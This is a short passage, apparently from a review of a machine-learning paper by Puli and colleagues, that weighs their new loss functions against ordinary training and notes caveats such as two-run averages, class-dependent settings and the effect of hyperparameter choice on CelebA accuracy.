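All four new losses did better than the other methods on every dataset, and training with them took no longer than with an ordinary loss. But each figure is an average over only two runs, and the new losses also had settings that varied by class to handle class imbalance. The networks were overparameterised, so the theorem about equal margins doesn't explain the gains.

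On CelebA, using group labels in the validation set to choose settings made about as much difference as changing the loss. It raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 57.5% to 72.8%. The best ordinary run used a large learning rate and a strong weight penalty, and its loss was similar in the majority and minority groups. Puli and colleagues suggest that these settings keep the margins from growing, much as their own losses do.
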